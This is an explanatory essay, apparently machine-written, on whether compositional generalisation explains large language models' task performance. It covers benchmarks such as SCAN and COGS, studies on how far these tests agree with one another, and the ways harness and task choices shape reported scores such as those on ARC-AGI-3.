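# Does compositional generalisation explain the task performance of large language models?

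## The question and the background it needs

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who knows the word "twice" and then learns a new verb can follow an instruction that combines the two without further teaching. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have some of this ability and also do well on a wide range of tasks. In *From Words to Worlds*, Dhar and Søgaard (2024) asked whether this ability helps explain their success.

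Almost every request that a large language model receives is a new combination of familiar parts, so compositional generalisation seems a natural explanation for its performance. Yet for years neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models, succeeded at practical work such as translation while failing very simple tests of recombination.

### The puzzle

Lake and Baroni introduced the best-known of these tests in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They built a small artificial language, SCAN, with 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct response to "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent neural networks, then the leading design for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

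The results depended heavily on how the commands were split between training and testing. With a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right, although it had seen none of them before. In another split, the training set included "jump" only by itself, but included verbs such as "run" and "walk" in all their combinations. On the commands that combined "jump" with something else, the best network scored 1.2%.

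The same procedure with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni suggest this is probably because the action of turning left also occurs in the correct responses to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had already seen it combined with other actions. The training data contained no such combinations for "jump". When Lake and Baroni added 8 combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn to combine "jump" with other words, but they needed many combined examples to do so, and Lake and Baroni suspected that people would not need any.

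Lake and Baroni found both the success and the failure in a small translation experiment. They trained a network on short English sentences and their French translations, and it scored a respectable 28.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. They then added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French equivalent to the training data and trained a fresh network. It scored about the same on ordinary sentences but correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are daxy".

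In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) called it "perplexing" that neural networks do well at practical tasks such as translation but fail tests of compositional generalisation. If compositional generalisation is a core requirement for understanding language, networks that lack it should not be good at translation. Either the tests missed something the networks could do, or the practical success had another source, though both could be partly true. In their own translation experiments, SCAN-style composition helped most clearly where training data was scarce or unlike the test data.

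### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To write a longer text, a program appends a likely token and runs the model again on the result.

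The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. These weights make up most of the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its central component, attention, lets the model combine information from different places in the text, for instance to connect "it" with "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

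Training has several stages. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in text and code, often trillions of words of it. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

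Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data or training computation. It is distinct from these kinds of training, but developers use it with all of them. Scaling or any of these kinds of training can raise a model's scores, and a higher score does not show how the model improved. After instruction tuning, for example, a model may score higher because it now gives answers in the form the examiner expects, even though its compositional ability has not changed.

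Those scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare systems. Millière and Buckner caution that a score is fallible evidence of competence, the underlying capacity for the task. A model can succeed without using that capacity, or fail for reasons unrelated to it.

One wrong reason is that the model has already seen the answer. Researchers therefore want to know whether a test item lies inside or outside the training distribution, meaning the range of cases the training examples represent and how often each kind occurs. An item lies outside it when the training data offers little or no support for cases of that kind. "Jump twice" was outside because Lake and Baroni controlled the training data and had removed everything like it. Pretraining collections are far too large to control in this way. Dhar and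 Søgaard argue that tests such as SCAN do not suit large language models, partly because the models may have already seen the test expressions.

Better record-keeping would still not settle whether two cases are alike, because that depends on how one describes them. Lake and Baroni's training and test commands differ sharply in their word frequencies, because "jump" appears with quite different words in each. But the commands are much the same when described by rules with a slot for any verb ("to do x twice, do x and then do x again"), as Lake and Baroni pointed out. The test commands would therefore be familiar to a network that had found the rules, but not to one that had picked up only the surface statistics.

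### Compositionality, productivity and systematicity

Under the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same three words and differ in meaning only because the words are in a different order. Idioms are the usual exception. For example, "kick the bucket" means "die", which nobody could work out from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket".

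Philosophers often credit the principle to the logician Gottlob Frege. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that Frege never explicitly formulated it, but his former student Rudolf Carnap did. Russin and colleagues also distinguish two readings of the principle. The first is a claim about meaning itself. The second is a psychological hypothesis that people understand a sentence by assembling the meanings of its parts according to rules they know tacitly. Only the psychological reading could explain people's behaviour, because a language may have a compositional structure that its speakers don't use.

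The principle became important in the study of the mind because it accounts for two facts about language. Productivity is the ability to produce and understand a practically unlimited number of new sentences using a finite set of words and rules. A speaker can keep extending a sentence with "and" and still understand it, within the limits of memory and patience. Systematicity is the lawful link between abilities, such that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Someone who had learned English as a list of whole sentences might understand only one of these, but ordinary speakers understand both.

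In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used these facts to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Dhar and Søgaard reopened that dispute for language models.

### Two conditions on a model of cognition

Dhar and Søgaard set two conditions that a neural network should ideally meet to serve as a model of cognition. It should be compositional in both its internal representations and its behaviour, and its compositionality should explain its performance, meaning that it improves by learning compositional strategies. After experiments on twelve models, they concluded that compositionality may explain some gains in performance and not others.

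A model can be capable of compositional generalisation without that ability explaining its performance on a given task. For example, a model might have learned the rules of long multiplication and also memorised the product of every pair of two-digit numbers. It multiplies six-digit numbers correctly by applying the rules, so it is compositional in a legitimate sense. On a benchmark of two-digit products, it retrieves the memorised answers and scores full marks. It would get the same score without the rules, so its compositional ability does not explain that score.

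The conclusion about the same model would be the opposite on a benchmark of six-digit products. We therefore have to specify which performance we mean before we can say whether compositionality explains it. Dhar and Søgaard similarly write that researchers must "be precise about what (relevant) performance is at play".

Correct answers alone may not show whether a model is generalising compositionally. Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. Both would understand every sentence in the language. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker understands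 it in others. Only the speaker who knows the rule will. Lake and Baroni's "jump" test has essentially this form.

Evans's remedy is a good test of whether someone has a compositional system. It is weaker evidence about whether they used that system on the original hundred sentences, since a speaker might have both the rule and the list, like the model that multiplies. Russin and colleagues insist that a compositional system explains what people say and understand only if they use it when speaking and understanding. Likewise, such a system explains a language model's benchmark scores only if the model uses it on the benchmark tasks.

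### What the strongest models do

As of December 2026, the performance to be explained includes research mathematics and long software tasks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It also reported that independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several checkers. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had about even odds of success on software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a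 working week.

Most experiments on composition used models much smaller than the strongest ones. Lake and Baroni's best overall network had two layers of 200 units each. Dhar and Søgaard's models included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which were already modest in size by the standards of 2024. Findings from these experiments may not carry over to the strongest models. A larger model may succeed where a smaller one failed, or it may solve problems in a different way from the one researchers identified in the smaller model.

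The puzzle arose with earlier networks and remains with current models. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes current models as able to solve superhuman tasks but still unreliable at solving unseen problems by composing familiar ones.

### Why the answer matters

A hundred separate language model skills can be combined into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and no one will test every combination. The practical approach is to test each skill separately and infer from the results how well the model will perform on a task that combines them.

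If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and combining the steps adds no further errors, it should complete the joint task 81% of the time. A model that composes badly will score lower, so the separate tests will overstate its ability. But a model may also score above 81% because it was trained on the joint task as a whole and doesn't need to go through the steps, in which case the separate tests understate its ability. Predicting performance on joint tasks from separate skills therefore depends on the assumption that the model does the joint task by combining those skills.

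The inference also depends on a complete list of the skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills in one dimension did not transfer strongly to harder tasks, such as building a KD-tree (a structure for organising points in space), which required skills that the training had left out. The model lacked some of the necessary skills, so this was not simply a failure to compose, but it would surprise someone trying to predict the model's behaviour as much as such a failure would.

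Compositional ability may also affect how much training data a model needs. Zhang and colleagues argue that unless systems compose the individual lessons they learn, every new domain will need its own training data, even when the model can already solve all the subproblems. Lake and Baroni similarly suggested that the networks of 2017 probably needed very large training sets in part because they lacked systematicity. If so, compositional ability could explain how little data a model needs to reach a given score, even where a less compositional model would reach the same score with enough data.

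## What compositional generalisation is, and whether its tests agree

Researchers apply the word "compositional" to three things: a model's behaviour on new combinations, its internal representations, and the process by which it reaches an answer. For example, a model might be asked for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*. Its behaviour is compositional if it answers such questions correctly even when the film and the year never appeared together in its training data. Its representations are compositional if its internal states encode the parts of the question separately, so that "director" contributes much the same information whatever the film. Its process is compositional if it first works out that the director is Martin Scorsese and then uses his name to find the year, 1942.

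A model can answer correctly without a compositional process. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate results inside Llama 3 (3B), a small model from Meta. After each layer, they converted the model's internal state into the words it most favoured. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word ("bogus" to "auténtico"), the English opposite, "authentic", typically appeared before the answer. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name typically did not appear. They call the first process compositional and the second direct. "Direct" means only that they detected no intermediate result, and the director's name may still be present in a form that their method cannot read.

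A model can also have compositional representations without behaving compositionally. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer had to recombine hidden variables. The experimenters could read the variables from the network's internal activity, but the network did not use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) likewise found that models contained information about the meaning of phrases but often answered questions about those phrases wrongly.

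A compositional process can still give a wrong answer. A model asked to add 100 to 922 and double the result might correctly reach 1,022 but then double it to 2,144 instead of 2,044. A program can also produce an intermediate result without using representations that have parts. To answer questions about the birth year of a film's director, it could store each whole question next to the director's name, then look up the birth year from the name.

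Compositional generalisation is a behaviour, and compositional representations and processes are possible explanations of it. The distinction matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn began the dispute with an argument about representations, while most benchmarks measure only behaviour. According to Vegner and colleagues, success on a test is evidence of systematic representations only if the task requires them. Failure is ambiguous too, since a network may have suitable representations but be unable to use them, much as a distracted child may fail to show what it understands.

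### Five tests of behaviour

The principle of compositionality gives little guidance on which behaviour to test. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that the principle rules nothing out without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning. Even a bare list of sentences and their meanings would satisfy it, because each sentence could be treated as a single part. Hupkes and colleagues therefore collected five more specific ideas from linguistics and philosophy and turned each into a test. They tried the tests on an artificial language, PCFG SET, in which every instruction describes an edit to a string of letters. For example, the correct response to "repeat A B C" is A B C A B C.

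Hupkes and colleagues test systematicity with two parts that each occur in the training data but never together, like "brown" and "cat" for someone who has met only "brown dog" and "black cat". They add that any network that handles unseen input must have learned some parts and some rule for recombining them. The important question is whether those are the parts and rules that people had in mind.

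In this set of tests, the productivity test measures whether a network trained on instructions with up to eight operations can carry out instructions with nine or more. A network can do well on new pairs of words and still fail this one, for example because it fails to track its position in a long instruction.

Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. Hupkes and colleagues create artificial synonyms and check whether swapping them changes the network's output. In the easier version, both words occur equally often and in similar contexts. In the harder version, one of them occurs only in very short instructions, so the network can learn that the words are synonyms only from their shared effect.

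Localism is the idea that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, not on how those parts got their meanings. Arithmetic is local, since replacing (2 + 3) with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3) does not change the result. The experimenters test for localism by making the network process the parts separately first and comparing the result with its output for the whole instruction. Natural language is not always local. Two logical truths hold in exactly the same circumstances, but Peter may believe one and doubt the other, so "Peter thinks that..." can be true with one and false with the other. A language model that processed every phrase locally would get such sentences wrong.

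The remaining test is for overgeneralisation, which means applying a rule to an exception. Children who say "goed" instead of "went" have evidently learned the rule for the past tense, since they are unlikely to have heard the word from adults. Hupkes and colleagues put exceptions into the training data and check whether the network at first applies the general rule to them. If it does, they count this as evidence that it has learned the rule.

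A network may pass some of these tests and fail others, so a claim about compositional ability is incomplete without the kind of combination involved.

### From "jump twice" to "turncoat"

Lake and Baroni designed the artificial language SCAN to be compositional. In "jump twice", "jump" stands for the action JUMP, and "twice" means doing the preceding action two times. In "turn left after jump twice", "twice" applies only to "jump", and "after" means that the second half of the command is carried out first. The correct response is therefore JUMP JUMP followed by a left turn.

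How much a correct response shows about compositional generalisation depends on the training data. Vegner and colleagues use the philosopher Robert Hadley's 1994 scale of systematicity. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new sentences only if each word appears in a position it occupied in training. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John". A learner with quasi-systematicity can also do this for sentences with other sentences embedded in them. A learner with strong systematicity can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training.

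On this scale, SCAN's random split is an easy test. Even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of the commands, each simple test command (one without "and" or "after") had appeared about eight times on average within the training commands. Vegner and colleagues suspect that weak systematicity is enough for this split. The split that presents "jump" only by itself in training is meant to require strong systematicity, because the model has never seen the word before "twice" or after "and". But Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks could achieve good scores on SCAN without any systematicity.

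COGS, a dataset that Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, requires a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. It tests two kinds of generalisation. Lexical generalisation means interpreting a familiar word in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before, such as a noun that is the object of a test sentence but was only a subject in training. Structural generalisation means interpreting a new structure. For example, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but they also describe subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned".

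Poor scores on the structural items depend partly on how COGS writes its formulas. In 2023, Wu and colleagues released ReCOGS, a version that removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed some other details of format without changing their meaning. The same models did much better on structural generalisation. The term "structural generalisation" also causes some confusion. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses it for recognising or producing grammatical forms, whether or not the model interprets them correctly.

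Ordinary English phrases raise a difficulty that SCAN and COGS avoid. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, even though elephants are animals. "Red" picks out nearly the same things whichever noun follows, whereas "small" means small for a thing of that kind. "Small elephant" is still compositional, because anyone who knows the two words and how they combine can work out what the phrase means, but the rule is more complicated than adding one property to another. A model that copied the pattern of "red car" would wrongly conclude that a small elephant is a small animal. Dhar and Søgaard use examples like these to test systematicity.

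"Turncoat" is a different problem, because it means a traitor, and no rule for joining "turn" and "coat" gives that meaning. A model should simply remember the word. Dhar and Søgaard's test gives a model credit if its internal representation of "coat" is closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". They describe this as a test of overgeneralisation, but they score it in the opposite direction from Hupkes and colleagues, who give a network credit for having learned the general rule when it applies that rule to an exception. Dhar and Søgaard's test penalises a network for doing so.

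Both choices are defensible, since a competent speaker needs to know the rule and its exceptions. But a high score on the "turncoat" test partly reflects memory for unusual words. If that score rose with performance on other tasks, better memory could explain both increases.

### Whether reasoning in several steps counts

Researchers also disagree about how far the term extends beyond language. Dhar and Søgaard focus on "meaning construction from constituent representations" and set aside work on multi-hop reasoning, in which each step uses the result of the one before, as in the *Cape Fear* question. Khandelwal and Pavlick use the term more broadly, calling a task compositional if it can be written as g(f(x)), where the function g takes the output of the function f as its input. In their example, x is the film, f gives its director, and g gives a person's year of birth. Xu, Shi and Liang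 (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, define compositional ability more broadly still, as solving unseen complex tasks that combine two or more simple ones.

A good argument supports the narrow view. A person can understand the phrase "the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*" without knowing the year, because the parts of the phrase determine its meaning, but the answer also depends on facts about the world. Someone who fully understands the phrase may therefore answer wrongly because they don't know a fact or fail to recall it.

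The argument for the broad view is that large language models also write programs and prove theorems, so a definition limited to the meaning of phrases would exclude most of what they do. The broad view still keeps the central idea of compositionality, since f and g are familiar parts and they are combined by applying them in a certain order. Both uses of the word are legitimate, but a result about adjectives and nouns may not hold for chains of reasoning, or vice versa.

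*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* gives the most detailed version of the broad definition. It represents a task as a dependency graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is one use of a skill, which is a function that turns an input into an output. An arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the output of the first. A node's input combines these earlier outputs with information from the task itself, such as the next number to process. The final node's output is the answer.

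The paper's example is building a binary search tree, which stores numbers so that a program can find them quickly. At every point in the tree, smaller numbers go to the left and larger ones to the right. To build a tree from 1, 2 and 3, one inserts 1 into an empty tree, then 2 to the right of 1, then 3 to the right of 2. The dependency graph has three nodes in a row, one for each number. All three use the same skill, insertion, and each after the first needs the tree that the previous one produced.

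This is the simplest of three levels, a single-skill chain. It is difficult because of its length, since an early mistake spoils everything that follows. A multi-skill chain is also a single sequence of steps, but it mixes skills, such as insertions and deletions, so the model has to switch between them while keeping track of the tree. The hardest level is the branch-merge graph, in which separate lines of work split and later come together. The paper uses the segment tree, a structure that summarises stretches of a list. The model can summarise the two halves in either order, but it has to recall both summaries to combine them, and one of them may be far back in its working.

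With this definition, researchers can say in advance how one task is harder than another, and the paper used it to compare training on single skills with training on whole tasks. But the definition describes the task, not the model. A model that had seen many trees might produce the tree for 1, 2 and 3 without inserting anything. The level also depends on what the researcher counts as a skill. Insertion consists of comparing numbers and moving left or right, so if these count as separate skills, the single-skill chain becomes a multi-skill chain.

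### When the model has read the test

Tests such as SCAN work only if the test combinations are missing from the training data, and researchers cannot ensure this for a model trained on much of the web. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. A combination left out of the examples in the prompt may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

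Leakage makes it hard to interpret success. A model that correctly handles "the cake on the table burned" may have generalised from other sentences, or its training data may have contained thousands with the same structure. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. That would exclude the models whose performance most needs explaining, because they are far too expensive to retrain for an experiment.

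Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a test that doesn't need unseen combinations. They show the model all the examples and have it write a program that reproduces them. A short program that treats each part separately and still gives the right outputs captures the structure that makes the examples compositional, whereas a program that lists every example captures no structure.

In their task, the input is a string of four letters and the output is a four-by-four grid of dots and asterisks. Each position in the string has two possible letters, which makes 16 strings. Each letter determines four cells of the grid, and no two positions affect the same cell. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and writes a Python program to generate them.

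Xu and colleagues then convert the program into a table of rules and measure the table's size, L, by counting the letters and cells in it. The ideal table has eight rules, one for each letter, and each rule links one letter to four cells. Its size is 8 × 5 = 40. A table that lists all 16 examples needs four letters and 16 cells for each, and its size is 16 × 20 = 320. Every wrong output adds 20 to L, the cost of listing that example in full. The score is

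C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40),

with any L below 40 or above 320 treated as 40 or 320. The ideal program scores 100, and a program that lists everything scores 0. An otherwise ideal program with one wrong output has an L of 60 and scores about 93.

The formula draws on a theory of compositionality by Elmoznino and colleagues, which holds that a set of examples is compositional to the extent that knowing the inputs allows a shorter description of the outputs. No procedure can compute the shortest possible description in general, so Xu and colleagues use the model's own program to estimate an upper limit on its length.

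They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with four arrangements of the grid, in which each letter controlled a row, a square block, a column, or four cells chosen at random. In a further experiment, each letter controlled a row, but the rows were no longer in the same order as the letters. The table gives the average scores of six of the models. The first four are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

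| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells | Rows in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Low scores had two different causes. With random cells, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs that averaged only 0.1 wrong outputs out of 16, but they came close to listing every example. GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly every output wrong. A test that counted only correct outputs would have given Gemini almost full marks, even though its programs were mostly lists.

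All the arrangements are equally compositional, since in each one, comparing two strings that differ only in one letter shows which cells that letter controls. Scores nevertheless fell steeply from rows to random cells. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models receive the grid as lines of text, in which a row is continuous but a column is scattered. If so, the measure reflects both how easily a model detects a pattern and whether it can use one.

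The measure also gives different results from the ordinary kind of test. Xu and colleagues gave four models eight of the 16 examples and asked them to produce the grids for unseen strings. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, got 100% right with rows, 87% with blocks and 53% with columns. Its scores for writing the rules were 64.5, 1.9 and 0. The two kinds of result were not significantly correlated across the models. Poor programming is unlikely to explain the difference, since the same models wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when they received the rules in plain language. The experiment does not show whether a model applies a rule that it cannot state, as people do with the grammar of their own language, or reaches the answers in some other way.

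Rule generation avoids leakage but measures a different ability, which is to discover a structure and write it down. So far it works only on a small artificial task, partly because converting the program to a table depends on hand-made procedures that may not suit other tasks.

### Whether the tests agree

There are many tests of compositional generalisation, and they may not give the same results. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they cannot directly observe traits such as extraversion. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to benchmarks for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two common checks that compare tests with one another. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent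 validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, carried out the most direct check of this kind for compositional generalisation. They used 18 splits of four datasets into training and test data. SCAN and COGS are synthetic datasets, with examples generated by rules. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions that people wrote, which the model has to translate into database queries. Four of the splits were ordinary, with test examples similar to the training examples. The other 14 were compositional: some held out longer examples, some held out particular words or sentence patterns, and some kept the individual parts similar between training and test data while making their combinations as different as possible.

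They ran six modelling approaches on every split. BART and T5 were pretrained language models. They trained a transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. The sixth approach, Neural-BTG, was designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

The results varied widely. On SCAN's "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and none of the other five approaches reached 1%. On longer SCAN commands, T5 fell to 14.1%, slightly behind one of the recurrent networks. BART scored 78.6% on the generalisation set of COGS, but 0.4% on the "jump" split. Neural-BTG did fairly well on GeoQuery but scored 2.8% on COGS. Almost any of these approaches could be called compositional or not, depending on the test chosen.

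Sun and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called concurrence. For two splits D₁ and D₂, it is

CONCUR(D₁, D₂) = CORR(P₁, P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the scores of the six approaches on each split and CORR is a measure of correlation. They used Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores. Six approaches make 15 pairs. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs that both splits put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 15. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no overall agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

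| Splits compared | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|
| The same split, run again from different random starting points | 0.76 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |
| Both from human-written datasets | 0.54 |
| Both from synthetic datasets | 0.22 |
| One human-written, one synthetic | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different splitting method | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same splitting method | 0.32 |

The average of 0.22 corresponds to two tests putting about nine of the 15 pairs in the same order and six in opposite orders. Chance alone would put seven or eight in the same order. The reruns set a realistic upper limit on agreement, because even the same test does not always rank the approaches identically. Networks can vary a good deal from run to run. In an earlier experiment by Liška and colleagues, only a small fraction of many networks that differed in their starting weights behaved compositionally.

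Sun and colleagues planned to treat 0.8 as high agreement, following earlier work on question answering, but lowered the threshold to 0.7 because agreement between reruns averaged only 0.76. Ten of the 153 pairs of splits passed the lower threshold.

Differences in the kind of compositional generalisation being measured probably do not fully explain why the tests disagree. Splits that used the same method on different datasets agreed slightly less than splits that used different methods on the same dataset. All four datasets had a split that tested longer examples, but the average agreement between these splits was only 0.16, and results for SCAN and GeoQuery were slightly opposed, at −0.09. The choice of data therefore mattered at least as much as the kind of generalisation.

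The human-written datasets agreed with each other much better. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that results on synthetic data may not carry over to realistic language, which fits what Chaabouni and colleagues found with SCAN and translation. But there were only two human-written datasets, both split by the same four methods, and they may have agreed because both involved database queries. Eight of the ten synthetic splits came from SCAN, which agreed poorly with everything else. COGS, which is also synthetic, had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36.

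The ten highest agreements cast more doubt on the idea that these tests measure a distinct ability. Five of them pair an ordinary split with a compositional one. The ordinary GeoQuery split, for example, agreed at 0.84 with a Spider split that held out whole query patterns. The other five pair two compositional splits, although the 153 pairs included 91 of that kind and only 56 that matched an ordinary split with a compositional one. A compositional test was therefore no more likely to agree strongly with another compositional test than with an ordinary one, whereas discriminant validity requires that it be more likely.

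This may be because compositional ability contributes to ordinary performance, so that approaches with more of it do better on both kinds of test. Or something else, such as the amount of pretraining text, may raise both scores. Rankings cannot show which explanation is right. For the same reason, a finding that compositional scores and general performance rise together would not show that one explains the other.

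Sun and colleagues found signs that pretraining affected the scores. They replaced certain words in COGS, GeoQuery and SCAN with meaningless strings, as Kim, Linzen and Smolensky had done earlier for COGS. The pretrained models' accuracy dropped sharply, but the other networks' accuracy did not. Some of the pretrained models' original success may therefore have come from having seen the words in pretraining. The drop could exaggerate this effect, because meaningless strings may be harder for a pretrained model to process for reasons unrelated to composition. The replacements also changed the rankings. Agreement between the original and altered versions of a split ranged from 0.23 to 0.69, always below the threshold.

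The experiment compared only six approaches, so one unusual result can shift τ considerably. On some SCAN splits nearly every score was close to zero, so the order of the approaches there may be largely accidental, although Sun and colleagues found no general relation between how difficult two splits were and how well they agreed. The most important limitation is that none of the six approaches resembles a current large language model. T5 and BART needed further training on each dataset, whereas current models can attempt such tasks from instructions and a few examples.

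No one appears to have repeated the experiment directly on current models. The closest work is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks. A repeat would have to deal with combination leakage and use models that differ in more than overall strength. If one model is better than another at everything, all tests will rank them the same way, and their agreement will be little evidence of what any of them measures.

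Testing models in invented languages is one way to reduce the influence of their training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that tasks in such languages were difficult for models that had done well on standard benchmarks. GPT-4, for instance, had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper argues that the new tasks might require a different ability, but that it is more plausible that at least some of the standard benchmarks lack construct validity. The difference in scores is compatible with both explanations. Deciding between them would require knowing whether models that do well in one invented language also do well in others, and whether those rankings differ from the ones on standard benchmarks.

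## What has to be specified before performance can be explained

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, and 99.9% in another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports both scores. The games were the same in both tests, and the main difference was the harness, the program around a language model that manages its context, tools and calls to other models.

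Anyone explaining how well GPT-6 Astra does on ARC-AGI-3 first has to choose which result to explain. A performance specification identifies that result by listing the system, the population of tasks, the scoring rule, the conditions and the comparison.

### Five entries for one result

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several mechanics, or rules about how its objects behave. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. The designers intended the difficulty to come from this composition.

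| Entry | GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% |
|---|---|
| System | The model with written reasoning, in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward the notes that the model keeps |
| Tasks | The semi-private set of 55 games, which ARC Prize does not release |
| Scoring rule | Credit for each completed level, reduced if the model uses more actions than a human baseline |
| Conditions | A short prompt that does not explain the game, no worked examples, maximum reasoning effort, and a limit on actions |
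| Comparison | The human baseline, or another model in the same harness |

The score of 99.9% comes from a different system, in which OpenAI's Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in this harness with its reasoning effort set to none. The model's parameters are the same in both harnesses, so what it learned in training cannot by itself explain the difference in scores. The ranking of models also depends on the harness. By December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% with an adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness, with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

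The choice of tasks matters too. ARC Prize made the 25 games it has published easier than the others. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.33% on these games and 7.78% on the semi-private set. A researcher could also limit the question to certain levels. Random play sometimes passes a tutorial level, so success there needs little explanation. Compositional generalisation more plausibly explains success on later levels, which *Schema* (2026) describes as recombining a game's mechanics into harder puzzles.

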